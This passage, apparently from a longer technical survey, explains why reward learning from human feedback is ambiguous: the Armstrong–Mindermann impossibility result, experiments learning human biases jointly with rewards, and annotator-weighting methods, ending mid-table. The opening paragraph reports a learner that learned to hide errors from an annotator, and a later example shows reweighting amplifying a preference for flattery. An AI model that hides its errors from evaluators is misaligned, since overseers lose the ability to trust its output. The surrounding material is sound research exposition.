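The researchers tested four settings of these two examples with a simulated annotator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the annotator's beliefs found it in three of the four. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led it to learn to hide errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also constructed a case where a learner with the correct beliefs can settle on a reward that fits the votes perfectly but leads to worse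 behaviour than standard RLHF.

In practice, designers have to estimate what annotators believe. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to proportionally small errors in G, but collecting more votes doesn't correct these errors in G. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a bound on the error in the inferred reward. Part of the bound shrinks as votes accumulate, but the part due to the wrong belief model does not. The learner could also estimate the beliefs from the votes, jointly with the reward, but this gives it another way to explain each vote, which can add rewards to the set that fits the votes but can't remove any.

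### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take this freedom to its limit. They suppose that the learner already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't teach it anything. It then looks for a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the part of a model of a person that turns a reward into behaviour, mistakes included. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the person's actual behaviour π:

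p(R) = π

For any reward and any behaviour π, some planner produces π when given that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three fitting pairs that they call degenerate, along with a negated version of the true pair. A machine that adopted one of these and maximised its reward would behave very differently from one that had found the truth:

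| Planner | Reward | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person would do |
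| The true planner, negated | The true reward, negated | Pursue the opposite of what the person wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann negate a planner by reversing the sign of its input, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Feeding the negated reward to the negated planner cancels both changes. The sign ambiguity therefore applies to every planner, not only to those with a β.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to enjoy a big win, and infers from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the call if paired with a suitable way of judging Bob's cards. Most observers could settle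 the question by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such observers already make many assumptions about how people think.

The standard measure of how badly a machine does is *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. If a machine has no information about the reward, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the machine can't tell which is which. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin to choose gives an expected regret of 1 either way, and no other strategy guarantees less.

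### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. A learner could likewise prefer simpler pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Surprisingly, the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

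Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the person's behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to build each of the degenerate pairs, so their complexity is within some constant c of the lowest possible. By a similar argument, the negated pair's complexity is within c of the true pair's.

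These steps are proved, but the paper's full conclusion also requires the true pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann label this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A true description of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour alone doesn't show which part of the payment is bias. People from different cultures judge this differently, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this judgement without finding one.

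This is good evidence that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The conjecture requires the true pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people act by pursuing goals in a biased way, that shortest program might work by computing the true planner and reward. The true pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs might be slightly longer because they have to contain the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in effect that the true pair contains information about what counts as a mistake, which the behaviour lacks. But a program can contain this information without being longer than every program that omits it.

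A slight difference in length could also have a large effect, because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the degenerate pairs needed 20 more bits than the true pair, the true pair would start out about a million times as probable as each of them. The proof limits the difference to c bits, but c may well be 20 or more.

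The negated pair is harder to rule out, because replacing "take the highest" with "take the lowest" and reversing the sign of every reward need not make a program longer. So even if the conjecture is false, a learner can't rely on simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express operations such as "apply this planner" or "negate this reward" in a short program. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. This leaves a gap in the formal argument, but the gap is of little practical use to a designer, who would have to know the true pair already to build a language that favours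 it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the pair whose reward is zero, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the other two degenerate pairs. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could still use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the zero-reward pair, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch.

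### How far the result reaches

No practical reward learner considers every possible planner, and the theorem gives no reason to think fitting a single β is hopeless. Under Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, unlimited comparisons of fully visible outcomes determine the total reward of each outcome, up to scale and a constant. The theorem shows that the restriction on the planner, not the data, makes it possible to recover the reward.

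Even fairly natural restrictions on the model of human behaviour can leave much of the reward undetermined. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average over time, the behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but generally nothing about how the other actions compare. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can recover the whole reward function, with a guaranteed accuracy that depends on how often the person visited each situation. The paper warns that this stronger assumption is unrealistic for people with limited abilities, because choosing with exactly Boltzmann probabilities requires perfect knowledge of what each action is worth.

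Describing people accurately trades off against keeping the reward identifiable. A large neural network can imitate almost any planner, including the degenerate ones, so a learner that models people with such a network comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions unless something else in its training narrows the choice of planner.

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes would surely help the learner in practice, but their answers are also behaviour, so the learner would still need a model of how honestly and accurately people describe themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with details as minor as the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases.

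### What counts as a mistake

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier posed much the same puzzle without the mathematics, calling it the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to extract any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano called the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open.

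Christiano argues that if a machine only has to match an expert, designers can judge its model of the expert by how well it predicts what the expert does. A perfect model then gives a perfect imitation, including the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the machine has to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts those are. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

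Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which no amount of observation could supply. One example is that annotators don't systematically vote for what they dislike. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and since their judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of them. They hope that a learner will need only a few, and that data can determine the rest. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later essay on the same result, adds that we attribute preferences to people so that we can satisfy those preferences, not so that we can predict people better. On this view, accurate prediction doesn't test whether a normative assumption is right.

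Every joint fit contains assumptions of this kind, even if nobody wrote them down. The details of training determine any assumptions the designer doesn't choose.

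## What happened when rewards and human biases were learned together?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to infer both how simulated people plan, including their biases, and what those people want. When the network started out as a near-optimal planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the available reward. Without that starting point, it earned only 3%, even though this version predicted people's actions best.

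Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people only make random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate such tasks resolves the ambiguity. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn them from data.

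### Simulated people in mazes

Each task was a randomly generated 14-by-14 maze in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. A move sometimes failed and sent the walker sideways. The learner saw the walls and the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning what the demonstrator would do from every square. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had biases:

- The naive discounter overvalues whatever is close and doesn't see this coming, so it sets off for a large reward and stops at a smaller one on the way.
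- The sophisticated discounter has the same weakness but anticipates it, and takes a longer and riskier route to avoid the temptation.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and may never notice the largest reward.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping and walks right beside the penalties.
- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that risk and makes long detours.

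Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves with Boltzmann probabilities, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

To score a learner, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that the score depended mostly on finding the single most valuable square, so a high score doesn't mean the learner got the whole reward function right. Since rewards and penalties roughly balanced, planning for a random reward function would score about zero.

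### Two ways to learn a planner

A standard algorithm called value iteration finds the best moves in a maze like this. It starts from the rewards and repeatedly updates each square's value using the values of neighboring squares, so that high values spread back along the paths that lead to rewards. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates ten rounds of this process but has adjustable weights. Different weights give different planners, including biased ones.

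Write f for the network, θ for its weights, and wᵢ, rᵢ and πᵢ for the maze, rewards and observed policy in task i. The joint fit is then:

minimise over θ and all the rᵢ: Σ mismatch between f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ) and πᵢ

The mismatch is the cross-entropy, so minimising it maximises the likelihood of the observed moves. The feedback model's free parameters are its weights θ, and it has far more of them than a model with one β. The same weights had to serve every task, so the learner could not fit a different set of biases to each maze. This assumes that a person plans the same way in similar situations, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

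Assuming that the planner is consistent across mazes isn't enough to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, because a planner that minimises the negated reward is also consistent across mazes. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

The first algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes the planner, and then infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. Because the planner stays fixed while the unknown rewards are inferred, this is calibration rather than a joint fit.

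The second algorithm gets no true rewards and assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated tasks. It then uses the network to make initial estimates of the rewards behind the demonstrators' 8,000 policies, and finally adjusts the network and the estimates together.

For comparison, two other learners trained the same network to imitate either perfect or Boltzmann-noisy planners, then kept it fixed while inferring rewards.

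### The results

The first column of figures averages over all twelve demonstrators. The other two cover only the demonstrator that planned perfectly. The last column gives the share of that demonstrator's moves that the learner predicted in new mazes, where the rewards stayed in place but the walls had changed.

| Learner | Reward earned, average | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
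|---|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint fit, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Joint fit, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner together with the reward beat both fixed assumptions, but most of its advantage came from not having to guess whether people were noisy. A designer who knew which of the two assumptions would work better for each demonstrator would have averaged 85.7%, less than a percentage point below joint learning.

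The joint fit also seems to have learned much more about noise than about bias. Before the joint step, it is the same as the learner that assumes perfect planning. The joint step raised the average from 47% to 86% for the six noisy demonstrators, but only from 86.6% to 87.0% for the six without noise.

Known rewards helped most when a demonstrator was both noisy and a hyperbolic discounter. The algorithm that learned its planner from known rewards scored 98.5% for the noisy naive discounter and 98.8% for the noisy sophisticated one, while the algorithm that learned rewards and planner together scored 75.8% and 77.0%. For the other demonstrators the two algorithms scored about the same, and the joint one was often slightly ahead. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more overall. One likely reason they didn't is that the algorithm with known rewards started its planner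 from scratch rather than from a near-optimal planner, which was a good initial guess for most of these demonstrators.

### The best predictions came with useless rewards

The joint fit without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's moves in the rearranged mazes, compared with 63.6% for the joint fit with it. It was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators, beating the other joint fit by 5 to 9 percentage points. Yet a plan based on its rewards earned almost nothing. A designer who chose between these learners by predictive accuracy, even on mazes the learners had never seen, would have picked the worst one.

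Shah described the result to Filan as "nonsense", meaning that the planner and reward together produce the right behaviour, but the reward alone is close to arbitrary. The score near zero fits that description. If the learner had found the true reward with its sign reversed, as the theorem allows, its plans would have led to the penalties and scored well below zero.

The score was also identical for all twelve demonstrators, at 2.6% with a standard error of 3.7 points. No other learner scored the same for every demonstrator. This suggests that the planner captured nearly all the differences between demonstrators and the inferred rewards hardly varied with them, though that is an inference from the table that Shah and colleagues don't discuss. It also can't be the whole explanation. One planner handled thousands of mazes with different goals, so it needed some information about each goal to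 predict moves after the walls changed. Perhaps the inferred rewards contained that information in a form that only the learned planner could use. A fault in the evaluation could also produce identical scores.

The assumption that made the difference between 3% and 86% was built in only through the network's starting weights. Filan objected that this makes the assumption's strength depend on incidental choices, such as training length and step size, and suggested an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner. Shah agreed that a penalty would be easier to control. He had used the starting weights because that was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

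### The cost of a neural planner

Shah and colleagues tested how much the neural network reduced the reward by replacing it with an exact planner, a version of value iteration made smooth enough for gradient-based training. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards.

The paper is inconsistent about the joint fit's score in this comparison. The text gives 86.2%, but the full results list that score for a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. They list 88.5% for joint training, which is how Shah and colleagues define the algorithm. Their conclusion stands either way, since the loss is about 10 or 12 points, depending on which figure is used.

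Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That's true for the demonstrators without noise. The exact planner was the wrong model for all five of the biased ones, yet it scored between 87.5% and 98.9%, better than either learning algorithm in every case. It failed on noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7% on two of them, which is why its average is only 71.9%. An exact planner with Boltzmann noise built in would presumably have done better on those, but the paper doesn't report one.

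The network's limits probably explain part of the loss. Shah told Filan that such a network can represent perfect planning only if it looks far enough ahead, and that he thought his didn't. Better networks might close the gap, but they would not fix the 2.6%, because a more flexible planner can explain the same behaviour in at least as many ways.

### Freeing only what people believe

Reddy, Dragan and Levine gave their learner much less freedom in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how the world works, but that those beliefs may be wrong. For example, a tennis player who hits the ball into the net may have misjudged the bounce. The learner can revise its estimate of the person's beliefs, but not its assumption about how the person plans.

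Reddy and colleagues also fitted these beliefs only on tasks with known rewards. The algorithm can in principle work without such tasks, but they report that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

Even when the learner knows the reward, it can't work out a person's beliefs from a single task. Suppose it knows that someone is trying to reach a particular square. It can explain any button press by concluding that the person believes every button leads straight to that square. This explanation fails when there are several targets, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's movements towards all of them.

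*Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes a simulation in which the user misunderstood what the buttons did, so someone who wanted to go left might press a button that moved them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, couldn't recover the rewards. It could when the researchers first learned the user's beliefs on known tasks and then gave it those beliefs. Learning the beliefs and rewards simultaneously did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. A joint fit may therefore recover something useful when beliefs are the only part of the human model being learned, but the two studies' scores aren't comparable because they used different tasks and measures.

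Reddy and colleagues also tested real people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, which Hong and colleagues later used, with nine landing sites and five attempts at each. The learner inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used these inferred beliefs to work out where a player expected each key press to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

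This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate, since nobody knows what the players believed. The assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even if the inferred beliefs were somewhat wrong. It inferred where players wanted to go next, so the study doesn't test whether the method recovers a real person's reward function. The model of beliefs was small, with at most seven parameters in tasks with continuous motion. Reddy and colleagues warn that a larger model would need stronger constraints.

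### Skipping the planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler method on Shah and colleagues' mazes. They trained a network on pairs of policies and known rewards to turn a policy directly into a map of the rewards, without a model of planning. Using the same total of 7,000 known tasks and 1,000 unknown ones, the method came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first algorithm in every condition.

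The demonstrators' behaviour therefore contained enough information to recover nearly all of the attainable reward, provided the learner had other tasks with known rewards to learn from. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the earlier method lost accuracy by first approximating the planner and then working backwards through it. Their result is not evidence for the joint fit, because their method never infers both a reward and an interpretation from the same behaviour.

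Known rewards can even solve the sign problem. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. A learner that assumed competent behaviour would have been misled, but this one was given many examples of where the true goals were. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for robots trained on the true rewards.

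That result took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 situations each, the score fell to 0.50, and to 0.02 on a harder task that involved picking up an object. When the labelled situations left gaps, the learner sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit. The method's theoretical guarantee requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it would not cover a person with an unfamiliar bias.

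### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of planning stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption. One of its examples is a film recommender that observes a person who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The person's early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, and the recommender isn't told when they stop exploring.

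If the recommender assumes only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average, it can simply predict that the person's latest choice is the best one. When the same decision repeats and rewards are between 0 and 1, following this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning. The recommender still can't learn how the other options compare.

If the person's choices approach Boltzmann probabilities, the paper's method counts how often the person picks each option and infers the reward gaps from those counts, as a learner can with vote shares. Suppose someone chooses between thrillers and comedies at random for 20 nights, then picks thrillers 80% of the time. With β = 1, the true gap is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. After 100 nights, thrillers make up about 74% of all choices, which gives an estimate of 1.05. After 1,000 nights, they make up 79.4%, and the estimate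 is 1.35. The error from early exploration shrinks toward zero, and the paper proves bounds on how fast. The bounds are weaker for options the person rarely picks.

However, the method requires β as an input, and a wrong value rescales every gap. The paper is purely theoretical, and its method doesn't learn the reward jointly with β or with the way the person learns.

### Has anyone repeated the test with real people?

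No published study appears to have tried Shah and colleagues' joint fit on data from real people. They name the lack of human data as a core limitation, and Schwarzer and colleagues also used simulated demonstrators. Simulation lets researchers score the inferred reward against the true one and collect thousands of complete policies, which no person could supply.

A smaller test with people looks feasible. Researchers could give participants a reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but hide it from the learner until the joint fit is finished. Filan mentions that economists also obtain known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, even to someone who doesn't value money in proportion to its amount. But this assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging them is one of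 the biases the test would need to detect.

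## How can learned annotator weights confirm their own errors?

A learner that estimates each annotator's reliability usually has no independent measure of it. The learner gives more weight to annotators who agree with its current reward, then fits the next reward mainly to their feedback. This loop identifies careless annotators and improves the reward if the first reward is roughly right, but if the first reward is wrong, the learner ignores or reverses the feedback that could have corrected it.

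A learner that weights annotators adds only one number per annotator, so it has much less freedom than the neural planner that Shah and colleagues trained. Researchers have also tested this kind of learner on votes from real crowd workers.

### One weight per person

The idea of learning annotators' reliability along with a ranking from comparisons goes back to Crowd-BT, a method that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. They wanted to rank items such as documents by using votes from online workers of uneven quality. Each annotator k has a quality ηₖ, the probability that k agrees with the true preference:

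P(k picks A over B) = ηₖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(r(B) − r(A))

With ηₖ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With ηₖ = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the rewards are, so the annotator's votes have no effect. With ηₖ = 0 every vote for A counts as a vote for B. Chen and colleagues describe annotators with ηₖ = 0 as malicious or poorly informed, and present the model's automatic correction of their votes as an advantage.

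Many newer methods instead give each annotator a rationality parameter βₖ, which can be positive, zero or negative. Two examples are BoRaEM, from *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), and TriTrust-PBRL, from *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026). *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for language models. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each possible true preference, and it estimates the true preferences from the same labels.

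### How agreement turns into trust

Hosseini and colleagues show how the loop works by calculating the direction in which training moves each weight. Write Δ for the current reward gap r(A) − r(B), and let the vote be 1 if annotator k picks A and 0 if k picks B. Each training step then changes the weight in proportion to

Σ (vote − σ(βₖΔ)) × Δ, summing over k's comparisons

Suppose βₖ = 1 and Δ = 1, so the learner expects this annotator to pick A 73% of the time. A vote for A contributes +0.27 and a vote for B contributes −0.73. The weight rises if the annotator picks A more than 73% of the time and falls if they pick it less often. The formula uses the learner's current reward, not the true reward, so an annotator who usually picks the answer with the lower current reward ends up with a weight below zero.

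The weights in turn determine how each vote moves the reward. A vote changes Δ in proportion to

βₖ × (vote − σ(βₖΔ))

If βₖ is negative, a vote for A therefore reduces A's lead.

BoRaEM works in rounds and calculates each weight directly, but the logic is the same. For each comparison a worker made, it subtracts the current reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. The worker's weight is positive if these differences sum to more than zero.

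How reliable an annotator appears depends on the learner's current reward estimate. Hosseini and colleagues point out that if the learner were moving towards −r instead of r, the same votes would reverse every weight update, and the learner would treat reliable annotators as adversarial and adversarial ones as reliable.

### An example with five annotators

Suppose five annotators each label 100 comparisons, and the two answers in every comparison differ in reward by the same amount. Three annotators pick the answer with the higher reward under r in 80% of their comparisons. The other two pick the answer with the higher reward under −r in 80% of theirs.

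A learner with signed weights can predict every annotator's behaviour exactly. Each annotator then contributes 80 × log(0.8) + 20 × log(0.2), or about −50, to the log-likelihood. With equal weights, the learner sees only that 280 of the 500 votes (56%) favour r. The possible interpretations compare as follows:

| Weights | Reward | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Three positive, two negative | r | −250 |
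| Three negative, two positive | −r | −250 |
| Three positive, two zero | r | −289 |
| Three zero, two positive | −r | −308 |
| All equal | r | −343 |

The likelihood strongly favours signed weights over equal ones but is indifferent between r and −r, because of the sign ambiguity described earlier.

A rule that favours positive weights breaks the tie in favour of the majority. The usual way to apply one is to start every annotator at the same positive weight. In the first round, the learner fits the reward to all 500 votes and infers a gap of log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24, in the direction of r. Three annotators agree with this reward 80% of the time and two agree 20% of the time, so the learner gives the three a positive weight and the two a negative weight of the same size. In the second round, it reverses the votes of the two. The majority for r grows from 56% to 80%, or 400 of the 500 votes,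 and the inferred gap grows to log 4, or 1.39.

If r is the true reward, the learner has found the right gap and has learned as much from each reversed annotator as from each reliable one.

But suppose every comparison is between an accurate answer and a flattering one, the three annotators all prefer flattery, and the two are careful. The votes are the same, so the learner does the same calculation. It treats the careful annotators' votes as backwards, counting each vote for accuracy as evidence for flattery. Equal weighting would also have favoured flattery, but with a gap of 0.24 rather than 1.39, so learning the weights made the error almost six times as large. A designer who checked the fit would see it improve from −343 to −250.

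Annotators rarely disagree about everything, which makes the problem less severe. The loop is most dangerous when a shared error affects a large part of the data. Suppose half of the comparisons involve flattery, and each of the five annotators picks the better answer in 80% of the rest. The best joint fit then gives the careful annotators a weight of zero. This discards their votes on ordinary comparisons too, because a single number describes each person in every context, a limitation that Liu and colleagues also note. If only a tenth of the comparisons involve flattery, the careful annotators' weights are about 94% of the others', and the joint fit does little more harm than equal weighting.

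The number of labels each person gives also matters. If the two annotators who follow −r gave 200 labels each and the other three gave 100 each, then 380 of the 700 labels would favour −r, and the same procedure would reverse the three.

### Which direction does the loop take?

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known reward. Each simulated annotator compared 256 pairs from a private set, so no two annotators ever judged the same pair and the learner could compare them only through the shared reward. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. They ran each mixture of annotators 200 times, with the learned reward starting either at zero or at large random values:

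| Annotators | Correct, zero start | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the reward starts at zero, no annotator agrees or disagrees with it yet, and all annotators have equal weight. The first step is then close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so it follows the majority. Later updates to the weights and the reward strengthen whatever that step found.

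Hosseini and colleagues say that a large random start points in an arbitrary direction, which the loop then locks in. That would explain a success rate of about 50%, but not 18%. More likely, a large random reward predicts the votes badly, which lowers every annotator's weight. The weights start at only 0.01, so the first steps may push all of them below zero, and the learner would then learn the opposite of how the majority votes, whichever group that is. This explanation fits all three mixtures and a further test with an even larger random start, where the success rate fell to 0% for the first mixture and rose to 81.5% for the last.

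Designers can avoid this problem easily. With a random start about the size of an ordinary untrained network's, the learner found the right direction in at least 92% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

The researchers then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten. With a zero start, the learner was correct about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number, and it learned the reversed reward when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators made little difference, so reliable annotators don't have to be a majority of the whole group.

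The learned weights also reflected how unreliable an annotator was. An annotator whose votes were reversed but noisier got a negative weight closer to zero. One who reversed votes at random half the time got a weight of about zero, so the learner mostly ignored their votes.

### Training agents on the learned reward

Hosseini and colleagues also used TriTrust-PBRL to train simulated robots. They added it to PEBBLE, a method that asks for new comparisons while the agent is learning and treats all annotators equally. In the main tests, three simulated annotators were reliable and one was reversed.

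On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, against 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons without tracking who made them, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator voted at random instead of in reverse, because random votes contain no information to recover.

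A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with five annotators and 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random annotators led to a score of 263. Replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the score to 533, because the learner could flip the reversed votes. By 3,000 comparisons, the difference had disappeared.

These results are good evidence that signed weights help when annotators' errors are independent and reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. But the simulated annotators chose using the same formula the learner assumed, and none shared a bias. A real annotator who disagrees with the others may also hold a legitimate minority view, which Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge their method could reverse.

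### Tests with real crowd workers

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on FaceAge, a dataset in which 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older. The correct answers come from the real ages of the people pictured. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for equal weighting. One reason for the tiny gain is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. Some of the remaining errors probably come from people who look older or younger than they are. Their faces mislead all the workers in the same way, so reweighting the workers can't correct these errors.

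On a smaller dataset, where workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, BoRaEM scored 69.6%, equal weighting 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

The benefit grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to FaceAge. Some clicked at random, some always favoured the answer on one side of the screen, and some deliberately voted for the wrong answer. As these workers rose to 44.4% of the total, BoRaEM and two similar methods with signed weights stayed the most accurate, while equal weighting became much worse. Even then, the original workers were still the majority.

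Shejole and colleagues' fully artificial tests are harder to interpret. They normally start every worker at β = 0.8, but they report that starting at −β performs identically to starting at β, because reversing all the signs leaves the likelihood unchanged. This explains why both starts fit the votes equally well, but not why they rank the items equally well, since one ranking should be the reverse of the other. They also drew the workers' true β evenly from −1 to 1, so reliable and reversed workers roughly balanced. BoRaEM's accuracy stayed high, whereas TriTrust-PBRL did no better than chance when the two groups were evenly split. Something besides the votes presumably set the direction of BoRaEM's ranking. If so, the tests show that BoRaEM can separate the two groups of workers, but not that it can tell which group is right.

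Learning weights can also make a ranking worse. In simulations without reversed workers, equal weighting did better than learned weights when votes were scarce. When 500 workers cast 2,000 votes, for example, there were only four votes per worker, which is too few to estimate anyone's reliability.

### When the learner starts with its own knowledge

A pretrained language model already knows something about the questions that annotators answer, and this can help it recognise a reliable minority. The best evidence comes from REALM, a method for training language models on labels from several annotators, which Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) describe in *REALM*. It learns to predict correct labels and doesn't infer a reward, but its weights have the same loop. For a question with K possible answers, it assumes that

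P(annotator k gives label y) = wₖ × P(model gives y) + (1 − wₖ) / K

Here wₖ lies between 0 and 1, so the learner can ignore an annotator's labels but can't reverse them. A label raises wₖ if the model gives that label a probability above 1/K, and lowers it if below 1/K.

On three datasets of real annotations, whose annotators varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one of these datasets, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The experiment used only the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least, with one label per comment. REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training and 96.3% for training on the correct labels. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

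The researchers also simulated groups of three annotators on five question-answering datasets. REALM ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 combinations of group and dataset, but its weights were not always accurate. The table shows the weight it gave to an annotator who was right 90% of the time, when the other two were right only 10% of the time:

| Dataset | Answers per question | Passes through the training data | Learned weight |
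|---|---|---|---|
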